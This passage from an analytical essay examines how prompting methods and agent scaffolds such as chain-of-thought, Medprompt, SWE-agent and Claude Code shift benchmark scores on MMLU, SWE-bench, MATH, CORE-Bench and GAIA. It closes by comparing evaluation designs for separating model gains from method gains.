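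A flat line on a chart of direct-answer scores can hide ability, as one BIG-bench task used by Kojima and colleagues shows. The model reads that three people each hold an object and then swap several times, and it has to name who ends up with what. Text-davinci-002 scored 31.3% when asked directly, about what a model that didn't understand the question would get by guessing among the three people. When it wrote out each swap, it scored 52.4%.

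This is the model-method interaction from the invented example, with model size in place of time. A forecaster who had only the flat curves in 2021 would have expected little from a model three times larger than GPT-3. One who had the step-by-step curves would have seen an abrupt threshold around 100 billion parameters (*NN Inner Monologue* puts it above 80 billion). Neither chart is more correct, because both describe the same models and the threshold depends on the prompt as well as on size. A prompt that helped weaker models avoid more of their mistakes would presumably lower the threshold.

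In 2020, GPT-3 was the only model above the threshold that was available to the public, and only some people had access to it. Anyone who tried the Holo trick on a smaller model would have seen it fail and might reasonably have dropped the idea.

### Did the slow spread of the idea matter?

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, used step-by-step prompting as an example in arguing that safety researchers should not hurry to draw hidden abilities out of existing models. Conjecture said that the method stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that once it became public, laboratories began training models to reason this way and made them significantly more capable. It concluded that the delay between the discovery and its spread had "drastically slowed down progress".

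Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Conjecture was criticising, disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought step-by-step reasoning became popular around the time of PaLM because PaLM was large and capable enough to make good use of it. He doubted that AI Dungeon was the source. He thought anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try writing out the steps, and that people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times. He believed any delay had almost no effect on the overall pace of AI. He also asked which important system owed its abilities to such training, since as far as he knew ChatGPT, Codex and AlphaCode did not.

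Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked why Conjecture believed the slowdown had been drastic. Conjecture replied that several sources traced the idea of step-by-step reasoning to AI Dungeon. It named PaLM as a large model that benefited from training on written-out reasoning, but conceded that it did not know what OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Its other, indirect argument was that more impressive models attract attention and money, and that earlier money has longer to compound.

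The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The record supports Conjecture on who deserves credit for having the idea first, because the 4chan posts of July 2020 predate all the papers on prompting GPT-3 to reason. But that does not show that the laboratories needed those posts. They could have reached the same idea independently, and the scratchpad paper and OpenAI's work on GSM8K suggest that by 2021 they more or less had.

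Conjecture's version also makes the idea sound more hidden than it was. Robertson's and kleptid's posts were public, and *NN Inner Monologue* says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely. But until 2022, nobody produced a benchmark score that would make a busy researcher take notice. The repeated rediscoveries show that the news had not spread well, but also that the idea was easy enough to come up with again, which limits how long its absence could have delayed progress.

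The flat curves support Christiano's explanation that the method spread when models were ready for it. Models below the threshold gained nothing from it, and the evidence from GSM8K suggests that the 2020 model gained less than its successors. But the explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the original GPT-3 was already large enough to benefit. For about eighteen months, it could have scored visibly higher on problems like those in MultiArith, but no published chart showed this.

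His question about which systems depended on this kind of training holds up less well now that reasoning models are some of the most capable systems available. Conjecture's example is therefore more important than it looked in 2023, but it doesn't establish that reasoning models would have arrived eighteen months sooner if everyone had read the relevant 4chan thread in July 2020. They also needed stronger models to start from and a great deal of computing power, which a prompt can't supply. Christiano made the related point at the time that when a gap exists only because nobody has thought of something, it tends to close quickly once people have a reason to look.

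Christiano's estimate of a very small effect on the overall pace of AI seems closer to the evidence than "drastically", although neither side offered a calculation. The effect on the record of progress is much easier to see. Someone reading benchmark tables in December 2021 would have concluded that the largest models could barely reason in steps unless trained to, even though transcripts showing otherwise had been online for well over a year.

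## Which other recorded jumps came from new methods on existing models?

Nobody scored GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning in 2020, so the size of that jump is partly guesswork. Three later records are better documented, because someone published scores for both the older and newer methods or went back and tested an older model. They come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects; SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs; and MATH, a set of math competition problems for school students.

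A tester can check a jump by running the older model with the newer method. If the older model then matches the record, the jump should be dated to that model's release. If it makes up only part of the difference, the jump keeps its date but is smaller. If it remains far behind, the jump still keeps its date, and better prompting of old models can't explain it.

### Google passes the expert level on MMLU

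In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra in *Gemini* (2023) and described it as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU. It scored 90.04%, while the benchmark's creators had put expert performance at 89.8%. The previous record was 86.4%, set by OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT-4's 86.4% came from ordinary few-shot prompting with five solved examples. Google instead had Gemini Ultra write 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, Google counted the most common answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of questions.

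| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (published by OpenAI) |
| One direct answer, in Google's comparison | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common answer from 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87% |
| The same, ignoring the chains when they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points when both are given five examples, but trails by about the same amount with Google's full method. Ignoring the chains of thought when they disagreed added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's, so the effect of this step depended heavily on the model. Google published all these figures, but its headline compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a GPT-4 score from a simpler method.

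Microsoft replied on 12 December with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023). Its researchers already had a method called Medprompt, developed for medical exam questions, which asks the model the same question several times and combines the answers. Using Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on MMLU with five calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. An extended version, Medprompt+, raised the score to 90.10% by adding simpler prompts and using GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer to help choose between them. Microsoft reported that the work took "just a couple of days". Most outsiders could not have repeated it immediately, because OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide the confidence scores.

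In a retrospective series, the milestone of a model passing the expert level moves back by about one month, from December to November 2023, because Microsoft used GPT-4-1106, which OpenAI released on 6 November. Microsoft did not report a Medprompt+ score for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, so there is no basis for moving the milestone back nine months to that release. Microsoft's chart gives GPT-4-1106 a few-shot score of 86.4%, but OpenAI had published that figure for the original model, and Microsoft probably carried it over. If so, the rise from 86.4% to 90.10% includes any improvement OpenAI made to the model between March and November.

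The change to the record is larger than the change of date suggests. Gemini Ultra raised the best score by 3.6 points in the as-reported series, but not at all in a retrospective series built from these results. The retrospective series may be unfair to Gemini Ultra, since Microsoft compared its own GPT-4 results with Google's published ones and had no Medprompt+ score for Google's model.

The milestone is also a little uncertain because both models passed it narrowly. Gemini Ultra beat the expert figure by 0.24 points and GPT-4 beat it by 0.30, but a score near 90% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions has a standard error of about 0.25 points.

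### GPT-4's rise on SWE-bench

On SWE-bench the method made a much bigger difference. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (October 2023), with 2,294 tasks. The model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and has to produce a patch, which is a file listing changes to the code. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, far too many for a prompt, so a simple search program picked out files that seemed relevant. To save money, the testers ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks. It solved none of them with the files the search program picked, and 1.74% when the testers gave it the right files.

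Much of this failure had little to do with GPT-4's understanding of bugs. Only 4.5% of its patches in the search condition were in a form the testing software could apply. The search program missed every relevant file about half the time. GPT-4 also had only one attempt and could not open another file or run the program. Under METR's scheme for sorting failures, many of these failures would probably count as spurious.

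In April 2024, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a scaffold with commands for searching a project, viewing up to 100 lines of a file at a time and replacing chosen lines (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). If an edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold rejects it and prompts the model to try again. The researchers tested it with the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo that Microsoft used for MMLU. SWE-bench Lite, in the last column, is an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

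| Method used with GPT-4 Turbo | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Search program, one attempt | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | not tested | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% |

On the Lite tasks, just over half of the gain came from giving the model a command line and letting it work over multiple steps. SWE-agent's special commands added another seven percentage points. The command-line version had a worked demonstration in its prompt and scored 7.33% without one, so the measured benefit of the special commands depends on whether the comparison includes a demonstration. The average cost of a solved Lite task also rose, from $0.13 to $1.67.

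The previous record on the full benchmark was 3.79%, set by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with the search program. SWE-agent more than tripled that record with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus scored 10.46% in SWE-agent, only two points below GPT-4 Turbo, even though Yang and colleagues had designed the commands around GPT-4 Turbo.

A retrospective series would therefore date the 12.47% score to November 2023, five months before anyone saw it and only a month after the benchmark appeared. The score can't safely be dated any earlier. The GPT-4 that scored zero in October 2023 was a June version that could take in about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Yang and colleagues thought many models' token limits were too small for this kind of work, and they did not report a result for the June version.

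Scaffolds kept improving after that. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with one called CodeR. It used this range to argue that developers should keep re-evaluating models, because outsiders can enhance them after training. *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several agents that follow a predefined plan, and its reported 28.33% came from only one submission per task.

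Neither different model versions nor sloppy marking seems to explain the tenfold range of scores under the single name "GPT-4". *UTBoost* (2025) lists all three results under the same November 2023 version and marks them again with stricter tests. The search-based score falls from 2.67% to 2.33%, SWE-agent's from 18.00% to 17.33% and CodeR's from 28.33% to 26.67%.

The original scores listed in *UTBoost* also give a rough idea of how much a better model helped at the time. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside SWE-agent raised the Lite score from 18% to 23%. Keeping GPT-4 Turbo but switching from SWE-agent to CodeR raised it from 18% to 28.33%, about twice the gain.

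Scores can also jump because the benchmark changes. To create SWE-bench Verified, software developers reviewed tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI dropped those with vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid solutions. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the cleaned one in its best scaffold. A chart that combined the two benchmarks would show the score doubling, mainly because the test became fairer.

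### Minerva and the MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created MATH, started a contest to predict the best score on it. The record then was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, about 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt recounts in *AI forecasting one year in* that a result of 50.3% came out on the day the first forecast closed. The forecasters had given such a high score almost no chance.

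The result came from Minerva, a Google model. Yuhuai Wu, who worked on it, told a forum of mathematicians that such a score "was predicted to happen in 2025" (Wu, 2022, *Minerva*). This is a fair reading of the forecasts, but it suggests that one model produced three years of progress. The results in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) make it possible to break the jump into its parts.

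| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Earlier published record (GPT-2) | 6.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | 19.1% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, one answer | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

Minerva is PaLM with further training, mostly on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Many ways of cleaning web pages damage formulas, so the developers used one that kept the formulas intact. With one answer per problem, this training raised the largest model's score by 24.8 points. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers added 16.7 more. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1% with one answer, ahead of the original PaLM, which is more than sixty times as large.

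Minerva's final score was 37.6 points above the forecast. Without the vote it would have been 20.9 points above, so the vote accounts for 44% of the gap. Measured in years, the vote accounts for only about a quarter of Minerva's lead over the forecast. Joining the forecasts with straight lines puts 50.3% in about May 2025 and 33.6% in August 2024, so removing the vote shortens the lead from almost three years to just over two. The share is smaller in years because the forecasters expected scores to rise faster later on.

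Both calculations add the vote after the training. Lewkowycz and colleagues give no majority-vote score on MATH for the original PaLM, so we can't calculate the gains in the opposite order. The vote would probably have added less to a weaker model. It added 11.3 points for the smallest Minerva.

The starting point was also too low. The 6.9% came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, after extra training. One reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that people had tried few models and methods on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, which was a reason to expect a wider range of outcomes. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, which was already publicly available, under the same conditions as their own models and got 19.1% without majority voting. That score alone beats the forecast for June 2022 and is about nine months ahead of schedule. Some of the progress credited to Minerva had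 therefore already happened, but nobody had recorded it.

So the jump shrinks, but much of it remains. Minerva's single-answer score is 14.5 points above davinci-002's and higher than the forecast for 2024. Later results also suggest that the forecasters underestimated the models and did not merely overlook voting. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025. The contest's forecast for the middle of that year had been 52%.

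Even 50.3% probably understated what Minerva could do. When the 62-billion-parameter version tried each problem 256 times, it reached the right final answer at least once on 84.5% of the problems. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model still solved more than 68% of the problems correctly. Majority voting scored only 43.4% with the same model. A better way of picking out the good solutions could have produced another jump without any new training of Minerva itself.

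### Jumps that survive

SWE-bench scores have risen far too much since 2024 for retesting older models to close the gap. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 held the top score on 1 September 2026, at 97.00%. In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the same benchmark with the best of several open-source scaffolds. The top three models in 2026 all ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a simplified relative of SWE-agent, so their lead did not come from an elaborate new scaffold. GPT-4o might well score higher if retested today, but it would have to gain almost 64 points to catch up.

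Some of that difference may come from memory rather than skill. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen these public projects during training. It later stopped using the benchmark for its newest models, and in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* it described problems that made the scores a poor measure of further progress. If models had memorised solutions, the jump in ability would be smaller, but the memorisation would still be a change in the model rather than the method.

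*From Medprompt to o1*, a follow-up study by Microsoft researchers, describes a stricter test on medical exam questions, in which the older models got the better prompting method. With no special prompting, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview comfortably outperformed the GPT-4 models with Medprompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made o1 worse, so an analyst who retested every model with the best prompt of 2023 would underestimate this jump.

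## How much does the method change the score of a fixed model?

The jumps on MMLU, SWE-bench and MATH became well known because they were large, so they are a poor guide to what a new method usually adds. Their sizes are also hard to compare, since ten points on one benchmark may take far more skill than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put methods on a common scale. They collected published results for fourteen techniques and asked how much extra training compute (the calculation used to train a model) would have produced the same gain.

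### Gains measured in training compute

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would raise a score as much as a given method does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score with the method, keeping the training compute at C.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the method.
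4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers use the compute as efficiently as possible, so C is the least compute that could have produced the first score.

Step 3 is the hard one, because nobody trains a series of huge models just to test a prompt. Davidson and colleagues often got around this by looking for a small model that, with the method, beats a larger model without it. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version did better with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. The examples therefore improved the small model's score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute (175 / 6.7) would have.

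| Method | Comparison | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Small GPT-3 beats the largest on SuperGLUE | above 26 | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats PaLM with 540 billion on GSM8K | above 9 (rounded from 8.7) | up to 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on short programming problems | above 10 | about 80 times higher |

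LATS is a scaffold that tries several courses of action and explores the promising ones further. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the last figure relies on outside estimates that GPT-4 used about ten times as much as GPT-3.5. If those estimates are right, changing the prompt alone improved performance on some tasks roughly as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

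Each of these values applies to a single benchmark. On two other question sets, few-shot prompting raised scores only about as much as doubling compute would. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they relied on what each method's inventors had chosen to test, and inventors tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well.

The gain also depends on model size. Step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, so a gain measured at one size may be wrong at another. Even at a single size, a second reasonable definition of the gain is how much training compute a developer could save by using the method and accepting the old score. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every size.

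A more awkward problem is that the ratio becomes very large when extra compute barely raises the score. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple trend to scores on MATH and got a gain of 1,200,000 for Minerva's extra training plus majority voting. They called some of the estimates made this way implausibly high. The flat direct-answer curves from 2022 would also inflate the ratio, because if no larger model can solve a problem without writing out its steps, no amount of extra compute is equivalent to the prompt.

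The figure for step-by-step prompting is probably too high as well. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easier to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller. So the numbers are a reasonable guide to little more than the order of magnitude in 2022 and 2023.

### Changing only the scaffold

Scaffolds are harder to fit into this scheme because a model without one often can't attempt agent tasks at all. More recent studies mostly run the same model with several scaffolds and compare the scores directly.

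*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Jason Starace, tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web search, file reading and several steps of reasoning. ReAct, the simplest scaffold, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress, and the third has the model write a complete plan before acting. Each model attempted every question three times in each scaffold, and Starace published the predictions before collecting the data.

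Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, scoring 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Those scores exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in the software connecting to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong answers cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Even these differences may overstate the scaffolds' effect, since noise alone almost always produces a gap between the best and worst of three scores.

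The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct kept its default web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gap is between ReAct and one of the others, so some of it may come from the search tool rather than from dividing up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides cleaner evidence because its scores can be compared across the two scaffolds that had the same tools. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, well below its score in the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

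Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller but tidier experiment, testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the most basic scaffold to the fullest raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while swapping models within a scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. They argue from this that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

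This result depends heavily on the models being similar. The team picked these three because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and adding GPT-4 would presumably have made the model look far more important. The team's most basic scaffold also could not retry a failed tool call or shorten a long history. Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. But six is the maximum possible in this design, random rankings would produce an average of four and a half, and two of the leads involved were half a point, or one attempt in 200.

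Close rankings change easily on simpler tests too. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models under 26 configurations, and four different models came first in at least one. Two of those four came first only once each, by margins of one question and three questions.

The broadest comparison uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that records the accuracy and cost of many combinations of model and scaffold. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues took its results for 18 models and predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the predictions more than adding the identity of the model. In the best cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance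 falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress.

Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues measured most of them against the same general-purpose scaffold, so a better or worse baseline would change all of those gains. They also caution that there isn't enough data over time to tell how scaffolds have improved. A wide spread in performance among today's scaffolds doesn't show that the good ones are new. If people had equally good scaffolds two years ago, better scaffolds can't explain a jump in capability since then.

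### One model, nine points worse or 36 points better

The same leaderboard has the clearest example of a scaffold changing the apparent direction of progress. In its version of CORE-Bench, the agent also has to install each paper's software itself. The leaderboard team tested most models in CORE-Agent, a standard scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that in December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that Opus 4.5, Anthropic's new model, did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

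| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

Over three months, the score of Anthropic's best model would have fallen 9 points if measured with CORE-Agent throughout, but risen 36 points if measured with Claude Code throughout. The published record rose 27 points, from 51% to 78%.

Dividing those 27 points between the model and the scaffold gives a strange result. Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model lowers the score by 9 points, and so does changing only the scaffold. Changing both raises it by 27. The interaction is therefore 45 points:

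interaction = (78 − 42) − (42 − 51) = 36 + 9 = 45

A Shapley decomposition would attribute 13.5 points each to the model and the scaffold. That split is arithmetically correct, but it does not show that neither change helped on its own.

Part of this may be luck. The scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, and each of the four combinations ran only once. The apparent nine-point decline in CORE-Agent amounts to four tasks and could easily disappear in a second run. The 36-point difference amounts to sixteen tasks, which is much harder to explain by luck.

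The leaderboard team offered two possible causes. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The results for Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized line, don't show which cause is right. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, so the newer model gained only about 4 points more.

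The 95% that many people remember for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code includes 17 extra points from corrected grading. The team removed one task that nobody could complete any longer and found that its grading program had rejected valid answers, for example because of tiny rounding differences. It corrected the grades of Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so the 95% is not directly comparable with the other three scores. Such errors were less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%, so faulty grading can lower the strongest models' scores the most.

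### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

If stronger models depended less on their scaffold, elicitation would matter less each year. Starace predicted this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, and the prediction held on the easier questions. Excluding software faults, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The difference may arise because an easy test leaves a strong model's score little room to vary.

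Smaller models gained more from a change of scaffold in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), a set of tests by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It compared Terminus-2, which offers a model only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Codex added 4 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for nano, the smallest version. GPT-5.4 led nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex.

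*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on scientific research tasks. MiniMax-M2.7, a weaker model, scored between 56% and 58% in every scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code and 68.3% in the far simpler Mini-SWE-Agent. So a developer's scaffold isn't always the best one for its own models.

Both patterns are easy to explain after the fact. A scaffold may help weak models more because strong models need less help, or it may help strong models more because weak models can't use an elaborate setup. A model's strength alone doesn't predict which will happen. In Starace's data, the model's maker predicted the gain better, because the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly helped Anthropic's models on the harder questions but did little for Google's or OpenAI's.

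*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the best scaffold for a given model varied with the kind of task. However, it ran each combination only once per task and did not fully match the settings.

An average over several models can hide how much the scaffold changes each model's score. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models follow banking rules under five scaffolds. The four-model average ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds, but Qwen3.8-flash-next's score ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, while the scaffold had no significant effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The evidence that the effect differed between models fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

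A scaffold tuned on one model also loses some of its value on another. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had AI models improve scaffolds for a particular target model, then tested those scaffolds on two other models. On three of its task sets, every improved scaffold kept only part of its gain on the other models. So an analyst who measures a scaffold's effect on this year's model and subtracts the same amount from last year's score will often subtract too much, and sometimes too little.

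### Are better prompts losing their effect?

Rewording a question now raises scores on school mathematics much less than it did in 2022. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. The table compares their results with those Kojima and colleagues got from text-davinci-002.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight solved examples with steps |
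|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% |

In 2022, the added sentence raised text-davinci-002's score by 30 points. It raised the score of Llama, a general-purpose model, by 14 points, and the scores of Mathstral and Qwen, which have had more training in mathematics, by about 2. Part of the difference arises because scores near the top of a test have less room to rise, but the sentence also improved the odds of a correct answer by less. It multiplied them by 5.9 for text-davinci-002, 2.1 for Llama, 1.3 for Qwen and 1.2 for Mathstral.

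The main reason is that newer models write out their working without being asked. Models used to answer a question-only prompt immediately, but Mathstral responds with a full solution. Llama is somewhere in between. In one example it gave a wrong answer, reached the right one while explaining, and then returned to the wrong one. So asking for steps now makes less difference. Writing out the steps may help as much as ever, but on a chart of question-only scores that benefit now looks like part of the model's own ability.

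Solved examples in a prompt used to raise models' scores, but now they sometimes lower them. Mathstral scored almost 11 points lower with eight examples than with none. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that a model given examples imitates their style even when its own is better. Developers still commonly report scores obtained with solved examples. Mathstral's official score was 77.1%, nine points below its score with no examples and one sentence added to the prompt.

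*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split across more models. Examples clearly helped older models such as LLaMA2-7B but did not help recent strong ones such as the Qwen2.5 series. When the team replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", the recent models' scores mostly stayed about the same, which suggests that these models made little use of the examples' content. Every prompt also told the model to reason step by step, so the results are evidence about the effect of adding examples, not about step-by-step prompting in general.

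Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from how models formatted their answers, not from better reasoning. Cheng and colleagues noticed that common marking programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, although the prompt told models to put the answer in a box. Examples taught the models to finish in the format the programs expected, and once the team fixed the marking, plain prompts did best. In an extreme case from Pushkin and colleagues, Qwen, given one solved example, scored 3.0% when a program searched for the answer in a set format and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state its final number. An analyst who overlooked this change in method could mistake the 84-point difference for a jump in capability.

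A prompt that suits one model can also hurt a newer one. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) wrote a strict prompt that forbade using common sense or outside knowledge. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 GSM8K problems with it and 93 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. GPT-5 did worse with the strict prompt, scoring 94.0% against 96.4% on 1,317 problems. GPT-4o's gain of four problems could be chance. The harm to GPT-5 is more convincing because it amounts to about 31 problems.

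Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, much of it at primary-school level. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that step-by-step prompting mainly helps with mathematics and logic, so it has lost most of its value in one of the areas where it helped most. This is decent evidence that step-by-step prompting can add little more to scores on easy problems, but it doesn't show that nobody will find another effective method, or that wording no longer matters on tasks that models still often fail.

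### Why some comparisons find almost nothing

In February 2026 METR reported that the best-known coding scaffolds made no clear difference to its results. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier test of the same model in ReAct. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier test of that model in Triframe, a scaffold in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

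To judge the differences, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of them (50.7%), so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was, if anything, slightly worse. A researcher read transcripts of the worst failures, corrected some faulty scoring and looked for cheating. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

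This looks hard to square with the 36 points that Claude Code added on CORE-Bench, since the model and the scaffold are the same. The obvious differences are the tasks and the scaffold on the other side of the comparison. The same is true of GPT-5 in Codex:

| Model in its developer's scaffold | Compared with | Tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | CORE-Agent | reproducing papers | 36 points better |
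| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | ReAct | METR's tasks | no clear difference |
| GPT-5 in Codex | Terminus-2 | SWE-bench Pro | 25 points better |
| GPT-5 in Codex | Triframe | METR's tasks | no clear difference |

The simplest explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are good but not exceptional, and that CORE-Agent was a poor fit for Opus 4.5 and Terminus-2 for GPT-5. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so both of METR's comparisons used a scaffold that already suited the model. The early gains on SWE-bench are consistent with this explanation, since much of the improvement came from giving GPT-4 a command line at all. Once a model has the tools it needs and a loop that doesn't hinder it, refining the scaffold further seems to raise the score much less, as in the comparison of three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

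Nobody has tested that explanation directly by running all of these scaffolds on both sets of tasks. The null result also has weaknesses. METR acknowledged that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a model OpenAI made for Codex, might use the scaffold better than GPT-5 does. The percentages show how often a scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

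These tests also differ from ordinary use. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that AI became dramatically more useful to programmers between April and December 2025, and that much of the change came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. It assumes that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than these tools, but the tests of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 don't support this. However, programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and giving new instructions, while METR's tasks run with no human present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, though there was no user to reply. A scaffold that makes it easier for a person to steer a model could therefore have made AI much more useful to programmers in 2025 without affecting METR's time horizon.

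## How should a trend analysis separate the model from the method?

The effect of a prompting method varies so much between models and benchmarks that an analyst can't subtract a standard amount for it. The analyst has to choose which models to test with which methods, and there are five main designs for these tests.

| Design | What it estimates | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at each date | What people had shown AI could do by then | Low, since the scores are already public | Mixes better models with better methods |
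| One method for all models | How models improved under that method | One test per model | The method may suit some models better than others |
| Equal tuning effort for each model | What a competent team can get from each model | Days or weeks of work per model | Equal effort may bring some models closer to their best than others |
| Old models retested with new methods | When an ability first existed | One test per old model and method | Some old models are gone, and newer ones may have trained on the test |
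| Full grid of models and methods | The effects of model and method, and their interaction | Models × methods × repeats | Expensive, and limited to methods people know about |

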